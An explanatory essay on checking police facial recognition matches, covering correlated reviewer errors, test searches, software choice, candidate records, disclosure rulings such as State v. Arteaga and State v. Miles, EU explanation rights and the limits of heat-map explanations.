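Mistakes are unlikely to be unrelated, because some strangers look more alike than others. Suppose one false match in five is so convincing that 80% of reviewers accept it, while only 6.25% accept each of the rest. A single reviewer still accepts 21% on average:

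0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.21

But the chance that two reviewers both accept is now:

0.2 × 0.80² + 0.8 × 0.0625² = 0.131

So about 13% of false matches get past both reviewers, three times as many as would if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. The table extends this to three reviewers.

| Reviewers who must all accept | Mistakes unrelated | Some look-alikes fool most people | The same look-alikes fool everyone |
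|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 13% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 10% | 21% |

In the middle column, the second reviewer removes most of the ordinary mistakes and the third removes few more. Almost all the remaining errors involve convincing look-alikes, which only other evidence is likely to expose.

No two examiners in Hicklin and colleagues' fingerprint study made the same false identification, which gives some reason for optimism. It is not known whether face reviewers' errors overlap as little, but researchers could find out from existing experiments by counting how often different people wrongly accepted the same pair.

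Requiring two people to agree also loses true matches. The same untrained reviewers accepted 67% of true pairs, so two of them would both accept only 45% if their mistakes were unrelated. Averaging their ratings, as Phillips and colleagues did, should lose fewer, because one reviewer's confidence can outweigh the other's slight doubt. A force could also send disagreements to a specialist, but in this example the specialist would have to review 44% of the true pairs and 33% of the false ones.

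Having two people review every candidate would be expensive, but a force could limit the second review to accepted matches and a sample of rejected ones. The second reviewer needs the rejected ones too, because anyone who received only accepted matches would know the first reviewer's answer. If reviewers accept 500 matches a month nationally and the service adds 1,500 rejected pairs, the 2,000 second comparisons would take about 670 hours at 20 minutes each, or the work of four or five people. The EU's two-person rule requires each person to verify the match separately, and hiding the first answer from the second person would be a simple way to keep the two checks independent.

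### Testing reviewers with known wrong matches

A force could also mix searches with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work. Staff would upload an image of a volunteer who has never had a custody photograph, so every candidate the system returned would be wrong. If the reviewer accepted one, the system would stop the match before it reached an investigator and show the reviewer the mistake.

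Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory in Texas, puts mock cases into its examiners' normal work. Test searches would give face reviewers the feedback that the Sydney passport officers lacked.

Feedback has produced only modest gains in face-matching experiments, so measuring reviewers' performance may be more valuable. It would show a police force what share of false matches its own reviewers catch with its own software and images, and the case for human review depends on that share.

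Measuring a reviewer's error rate precisely takes many tests. With 100 test pairs, the estimate for someone who accepts 21% of false matches could easily be eight percentage points too high or too low. To be reasonably sure that a reviewer accepts fewer than 1%, a force would need about 300 tests without an error. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours for one person. Forces could test each reviewer less if they pooled results, but they would then be measuring the group and might miss a reviewer who is much worse than the others.

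The tests also have to include people who are in the gallery, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone. The images should be as dark and blurred as real ones, or reviewers will recognise the tests. The wrong candidates are real people in a police database, so the force must make sure that no record of a staged search is later mistaken for a sign that they were suspects.

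### Choosing software whose mistakes people can catch

Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers accepted about 17% of the most convincing false matches from two algorithms and 29% from the algorithm with the highest acceptance rate, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who compares only the software's error rates would miss this difference.

Suppose product A returns a stranger in 2% of searches for people who are not in the gallery, and reviewers accept 29% of those strangers. Product B returns a stranger in 3% of such searches, and reviewers accept 17%. In 10,000 such searches, A produces 200 false matches, of which reviewers accept 58. B produces 300, of which they accept 51. Although B is less accurate and gives reviewers 50% more false matches to check, it leads to slightly fewer wrong identifications.

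The share of false matches that people catch would be a poor target for a buyer to set. If A's developer changed it to return another 100 strangers who looked nothing like the probe, reviewers would reject them all. The share of false matches they accepted would fall from 29% to 19%, but they would still accept 58 wrong names. A better measure is the number of false matches reviewers accept per 1,000 searches, along with the number of true matches lost.

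The evidence is too limited to rank actual products. Each algorithm's result in the strictest range is based on only three pairs of faces, and three different pairs might have reversed the order. A proper comparison would need hundreds of pairs and professional reviewers, and the buyer would have to repeat it after a major software update. The comparison would still be a small expense for a national system. The Home Office could have added such an experiment to the laboratory's test of the Idemia software, and could still run one before police forces start using it.

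### Recording the candidates who were rejected

An investigator who receives one name may not know whether the software ranked that person first or 32nd, where it ranked the man South Wales Police wrongly arrested. A record of the whole list would show the person's rank, the other candidates and why the reviewer rejected the closest ones. If two candidates seemed to match almost equally well, the investigator would have a clear reason to doubt either match.

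The record would also help show where a mistake happened. When police find the right person, they could check whether he was on the original list. If he was, the reviewer missed him. If he was in the gallery but not on the list, the software failed to return him as a candidate.

I know of no experiment testing whether writing down reasons makes face reviewers more accurate. It might slow down a hasty reviewer, but someone who has already decided can easily find reasons, as the Michigan examiner did when she cited Robert Williams's facial hair.

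Keeping full lists creates a privacy risk. With 300,000 searches a year and 50 candidates on each list, the records would link innocent people to crimes about 15 million times annually. An officer might become suspicious of a man who appeared on several lists, when he may simply have an ordinary face. Forces would need to restrict access to the lists and delete them on time. The custody photographs that inspectors found still searchable suggest that this would not happen automatically.

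### Tracing what happened after the match

Outcome tracing means following each accepted match until police confirm it, rule the person out or stop investigating. It would show how often reviewers send investigators the wrong name. But the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, and inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge what retrospective searches contributed.

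The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner traced 57 positive matches or leads to the Police National Database and 24 to the database of child abuse images. A lead may point to the wrong person, so the next step would be to record how many of the 57 the police later confirmed.

The outcome of a case does not always show whether the match was correct. Prosecutors may drop a case against a guilty person for lack of evidence, and an innocent person may plead guilty. If police count a match as confirmed because a witness picked the same face from a line-up, the figures will make the software look better than it is. Tracing accepted matches also cannot show how many true matches reviewers rejected. To estimate that number, a force could take offenders it identified in some other way, such as by DNA, and check whether an earlier face search had included them among its candidates.

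Linking search logs to case files takes staff time, but forces could start by changing which records they audit. Suppose a force makes 1,000 searches a year and accepts 20 matches, two of them wrong. The required 1% audit covers ten searches. If the auditor picks ten at random from all 1,000, the chance of including at least one wrong match is about 2%. If the auditor picks ten of the 20 accepted matches, the chance is about 76%. The auditor would also have to check each match against what the investigation found, because comparing the two photographs again could easily lead to the same mistake.

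## What can be explained about a match, and to whom

Someone arrested after a face search may want to know whether police ran one, how they ran it, and why the software gave two photographs a high score. Police can confirm that they ran a search and, if they kept records, describe how. Nobody can yet fully explain a score, because the numbers in a face template do not stand for features a person could name.

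| Who | What they most need to know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | How often the software is wrong with images like this one | Decide how cautious to be |
| Investigator | That the name came from a face search, how poor the probe was and who else was on the list | Look for independent evidence |
| Suspect | That police made a search, and which image and software they used | Offer an alibi, question the image or point to another candidate |
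| Court | Tested error rates, and how police got from the search to the charge | Decide how much weight the evidence deserves |

None of these people strictly needs to know why the score was high, although an explanation that exposed a mistake would help them all.

### Finding out about the search

The United States has no common rule on whether police must tell a defendant about a face search, according to *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC. Police may write in their reports only that they identified the suspect through "investigative means". Defendants can ask a court to make the prosecution disclose any search, but Lesley cites a 2025 Michigan case in which the court found such a request "too speculative". A defendant may therefore need some evidence that a search took place before a court will order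 disclosure.

Since October 2024, *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504* (2024) has required Maryland prosecutors to disclose whether facial recognition was used in a relevant investigation. They must also name each system and database used and hand over all results that led to further investigation. The section does not mention the match threshold, edits to the probe image or error rates. It apparently does not entitle the defence to the rest of the candidate list if police followed up only one name.

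The other possible matches can matter a great deal. In Florida, Willie Lynch appealed against his conviction for selling crack cocaine after prosecutors failed to disclose them. Lesley writes that the software had given Lynch's match only one star for confidence. Biometric Update's *Florida legislators schooled in biometrics as appeal court rejects other matches* reports that the appeal court ruled he had no right to see the others. The court found that he had not shown a reasonable probability that they would have changed the result of his trial, but this would have been hard to show without seeing them.

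### *State v. Arteaga*

In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with a pistol. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) describes the investigation. A state analyst searched for the robber's face, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent their footage to the New York Police Department, where an officer made a new still and returned a photograph of Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him from photo line-ups. One had not been there during the robbery but believed she had seen the robber earlier.

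Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, every edited copy of the probe, the candidate list and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph with its score and the top ten candidates from each search. The trial judge refused the rest. She reasoned that the New York police held the information, that the search had produced only a photograph that resembled the robber, and that the witnesses' choices had justified the arrest.

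The appeal court ordered prosecutors to provide the other 11 items. New York police had run the search at New Jersey's request, so the court treated them as part of the prosecution team. It also noted that no New Jersey court had tested the technology's reliability. The defence could use the items to challenge the witnesses' choices, criticise the investigation or argue that another candidate was the robber. The judges recognised that a line-up built around a false match does not include the offender.

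They nevertheless refused to exclude the witnesses' choices from the trial. Under the test they applied, a line-up's fairness depends on factors such as whether the suspect stands out from the fillers, not on why police suspected him. That test does not address the problem with line-ups that follow a face search, where an innocent look-alike can blend in with the fillers and still resemble the offender more than they do.

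Arteaga never received the details. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not provide them, largely because the match came from another state. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to go home to his children, so it is unclear whether the match was right. A year after the ruling, Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said that prosecutors were still telling defence lawyers to subpoena such information themselves, an answer the court had expressly rejected.

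### How *State v. Miles* narrowed the ruling

In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court unanimously decided in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) that the 13 items are not a checklist for every case. The case concerned a murder in Jersey City. An informant had identified a man in CCTV footage by his nickname and given police his Instagram account. Police searched with the profile picture and recorded "a positive match" to Miles. Relatives and acquaintances later recognised him in footage from before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

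The prosecution disclosed two candidate lists. Miles was eighth out of ten on one. The opinion describes the other list inconsistently, first as having five pictures of Miles in the top five places and later as showing five other people. If it showed other people, the defence could ask why police had not investigated them. The state police had no record of the search, so it was unclear who had produced the lists.

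Prosecutors argued that the informant would have led them to Miles anyway, and said they would not mention the search at trial. The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), argued that the software played only a minimal role. But the Attorney General accepted that police should disclose basic facts, such as the image they used and the matches they got. The court went somewhat further, as the table shows.

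| Items requested in *Arteaga* | Position after *Miles* |
|---|---|
| Software name, maker and version | Prosecutors must disclose them |
| Error rates and NIST test results | Prosecutors must disclose key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
| Original probe and edited copies | Prosecutors must disclose them |
| Matched photographs, candidate list, scores and their scale | Prosecutors must disclose them (Miles had received some) |
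| Information about the database, the analyst and the analyst's report | Prosecutors must disclose it |
| Source code and other trade secrets | The defendant must show a "particularized need" if prosecutors have good cause for secrecy |

Strictly, these duties apply only to Miles's case, but the court expects a fair trial to require at least this basic information in most cases. Lesley presents the ruling as requiring disclosure of any use of facial recognition. That is broader than the holding, because Miles already knew about the search and the dispute was over its details.

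Lesley calls the protection of trade secrets a loophole, but it may disadvantage defendants less than it seems to. The source code of a neural network mostly contains instructions for running the calculation, while its ability to tell faces apart depends on millions of trained values. An expert could read both and still not know why two photographs scored 0.91. Examining the code might reveal a fault in how the software crops faces or converts scores, but testing the same version on photographs of known people would be a better way to find out how often it is wrong. Miles's lawyer told the court he did not know how helpful the source code would be.

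One of the 13 items, a request for the "nodal points" that the software measures and the weight it gives each one, has a similar problem. The request fits older programs that measured set points on a face, but the developer of a modern network may have no such list to provide.

### When police have not kept the details

A right to information about a match is of little use if police cannot find the information. *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland* (Nazarian, 2025) describes a 2023 robbery at a phone shop. Prosecutors told the defence about the face search eight days before the trial, almost a year after the defence had asked for their evidence. They supplied a three-page email and said the search had returned only Johnson, but they could not name the software.

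The trial judge offered a postponement, but Johnson, who had already spent a year in jail, declined it. The victim had not identified him before the trial but did so in court, saying she was 100% certain. The jury convicted him.

The appeal court reversed Johnson's conviction in August 2025 because he lacked the information to challenge the search that had led police to watch his house, search it and arrest him. Postponing the trial would not have helped, because without the missing details he would have faced "the same trial" later. The decision does not bind other courts, but it gives prosecutors a reason to keep records. Arteaga, by contrast, won a right to such information but never received it.

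The court was less convincing when it warned that AI could "hallucinate" evidence, as chatbots do when they invent legal cases. A face search returns a real photograph from the gallery, so the main danger is that the photograph shows the wrong person.

Maryland's disclosure law came into force after Johnson's trial. It would have required prosecutors to name the software, but they could have done so only if someone had recorded the name. A bill published by the Virginia General Assembly addresses this by requiring police to keep records "sufficient to facilitate discovery", the exchange of evidence before a trial.

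### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give instructions to the organisations that use them. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A police force could use this information to choose a threshold or warn its reviewers about blurred images. But the article gives a suspect no right to see the instructions.

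Article 86 gives a person seriously harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. After wrongfully arresting a man, a police force might explain that a search of custody photographs returned his picture, a reviewer accepted it and a witness then chose him. If Kimberlee Williams's lawyers are right, that is far more than her accusers told the court. Article 86 does not specify whether the force must also give him the score, the candidate list or the error rate.

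The right has large gaps for police and border work. EU or national law can restrict it, for example to protect an investigation. It covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list, which excludes one-to-one checks that only confirm a claimed identity. A traveller rejected by a passport gate therefore could not rely on it. Lawmakers also postponed some of the Act's duties, including Article 13, to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so it may have little effect before then.

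#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as an explanation in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer relied on the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

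The court held that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The company could instead show how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A national law cannot automatically rule out access when a trade secret is involved.

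Explaining what would have changed a decision suits record matching. A benefit office could tell a parent that it stopped a payment because it found no record of a return flight, and that such a record would have prevented this. The parent would then know to prove that they had returned. With face matching, a man matched to a burglar's image could be told only that his score would have been lower if he had looked less like the burglar, which gives him nothing to correct.

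Like the SCHUFA judgment, the ruling does not apply directly to police matches. The Law Enforcement Directive gives people access to their data, but it does not list the logic of an automated decision among the things they may see, and countries can restrict access to protect investigations. An EU benefit office generally has to follow the ruling when it makes a solely automated decision. A police force could follow the same principle voluntarily, particularly by letting a judge examine information it considers secret.

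### How a heat map explains a face match

The usual way to try to explain why two photographs received a particular score is with a heat map, which colours the parts of a face that affected the score most. One way to make a heat map is to cover part of a photograph, run the comparison again and record how the score changes.

Suppose the CCTV still of the man from the bus scores 0.91 against his custody photograph. The program places a small grey square over one part of the custody photograph, recalculates the score, then moves the square and repeats. Covering a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels with squares 8 pixels wide takes 14 × 14, or 196, comparisons. The table gives invented results for some larger areas.

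| Part of the custody photograph covered | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Mouth | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Left eye | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| Right eye | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| Both eyes | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| Cheek with a scar | 0.93 | +0.02 |

The program would colour the eyebrows strongly, because covering them lowers the score by 0.08, more than covering the mouth or either eye alone. Covering the scar raises the score, which suggests that the scar had counted against the match. This helps a reviewer who wonders whether the scar, which the man in the still seems to lack, affected the score at all.

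A map made by covering one small square at a time would wrongly make the eyes look unimportant. Covering either eye hardly changes the score, because the other gives the network much of the same information, but covering both lowers the score more than covering anything else in the table. The square's unfamiliar appearance can also change the score, since few faces in the training photographs had a grey patch on the cheek. A blurred patch might produce a different map from the same two photographs.

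#### Testing whether the map is right

Researchers call a map faithful if it correctly shows what affected the score. One test covers the areas that the map ranks highest, then covers random areas of the same size. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster when the highest-ranked areas are covered. This test favours maps made by covering parts of the face, because it repeats that method. Another test replaces the network's trained values with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it was probably tracing the outlines in the photograph and revealing little about what the network had learned.

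Even a faithful map may not help a reviewer. When the software returns a look-alike, the score is high because the two faces are similar, perhaps around the eyebrows and mouth, and a correct match can produce the same map. The map shows the reviewer where the faces are similar, but the reviewer still can't tell from it whether they belong to the same person.

A heat map could make reviewers worse at rejecting false matches. Suppose reviewers like the Maryland volunteers who saw a "same person" label were also given a heat map, and it raised the share of true pairs they accepted from 72% to 80% and the share of false pairs from 25% to 33%. They would find more of the right people, and they might say they understood the software better. But their sensitivity, d′, would hardly change, because they would only be agreeing with the software more often.

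A test of heat maps therefore has to include false matches and count how many the reviewers accept. Asking people whether they find a map helpful or trust the system more cannot show whether it helps them reject false matches. None of the reviewer experiments described earlier used heat maps. In the nearest evidence, Carragher and Hancock found that adding a similarity value to the verdict made no significant difference to accuracy, which is a reason not to assume that more information helps.

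### An examiner's list of features

A trained face examiner can give reasons that other people can check. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which publishes guidelines for the profession, recommends comparing faces feature by feature. The examiner works through a standard list that includes the hairline, eyebrows, nose, mouth, ears, lines and scars, and notes similarities, differences and anything the image is too poor to show. For the man from the bus, the examiner might report that both photographs show the same notch in the left ear, and that shadow hides the right cheek.

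A defence expert can look at the same ear, disagree with the examiner, and ask why the examiner attributed a difference to lighting or age. The expert can't challenge a heat map in this way, because it marks the ear as important but doesn't describe its shape.

However, the report explains the examiner's judgement, not the software's score. The software may have ranked the photograph first for reasons unrelated to the notch. If a court hears that the software found a match and an examiner then listed ten similarities, the court may assume the list describes what the software detected. It may also wrongly treat the match and the list as independent evidence.

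Few searches produce a report of this kind. Arteaga's lawyers received a few handwritten notes from the New York analyst. The Michigan examiner who picked Robert Williams explained her choice only years later, when lawyers questioned her.

### Error rates or reasons

Some would argue that a court needs tested error rates more than reasons. Suppose one examiner explains every decision and is wrong in one identification out of 20, while another gives no reasons and is wrong in one out of 1,000. The second examiner's evidence should carry more weight. Examiners can also easily find convincing reasons for a false match when two people's fingerprints look alike, as the Mayfield case showed. A calibrated likelihood ratio has a similar advantage over an explanation of one score, because it measures how much more often such a score occurs when the photographs show the same person than when they show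 different people.

New Jersey's Supreme Court took up this issue for fingerprints five days after it decided *Miles*. *State v. French G. Lee* (Rabner, 2026) concerns a man convicted of burgling the same restaurant twice. A database search had linked him to five prints from the restaurant, an examiner agreed, and nothing else connected him directly to the burglaries. The examiner had followed the standard method and could describe its steps to the jury. The defence objected that describing a method does not prove it works. It cited a 2016 report by presidential science advisers, which gave error rates of up to one in 306 in one study and one in 18 in another. Prosecutors replied that New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for about a century.

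The court held that the trial judge should have examined the method's reliability before the jury heard the evidence. It appointed a special adjudicator to examine it now and left the conviction in place in the meantime. The same advisers had found fingerprint comparison valid in principle, though with more errors than many jurors would expect, so the hearing may well lead to limits on what examiners can say rather than a ban.

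The reply to this argument is that an accused person cannot do much with an average. A man cannot learn from an error rate of one in 306 whether his own match is an error. The rate may have been measured on clear prints when the print in his case is smudged, or on studio portraits when police searched with a dark still. Reasons for the match give him something specific to dispute. The FBI's examiners had to explain why the upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Brandon Mayfield's, and that explanation was a weakness other experts could attack. Robert Dillon could dispute his match by pointing to a scar.

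Both sides have a point, because the court and the accused are answering different questions. The court has to decide how far to trust a method, which it can judge only from tests with known answers. The accused has to show what went wrong in one case, and the basic facts that *Miles* requires would usually help him more with that than a heat map. If he knows the software version and has the original still, his lawyers can ask the police to repeat the search without the edits. If he then drops from first place to fortieth, he has a strong argument against the match without needing to know what any number in the template means.
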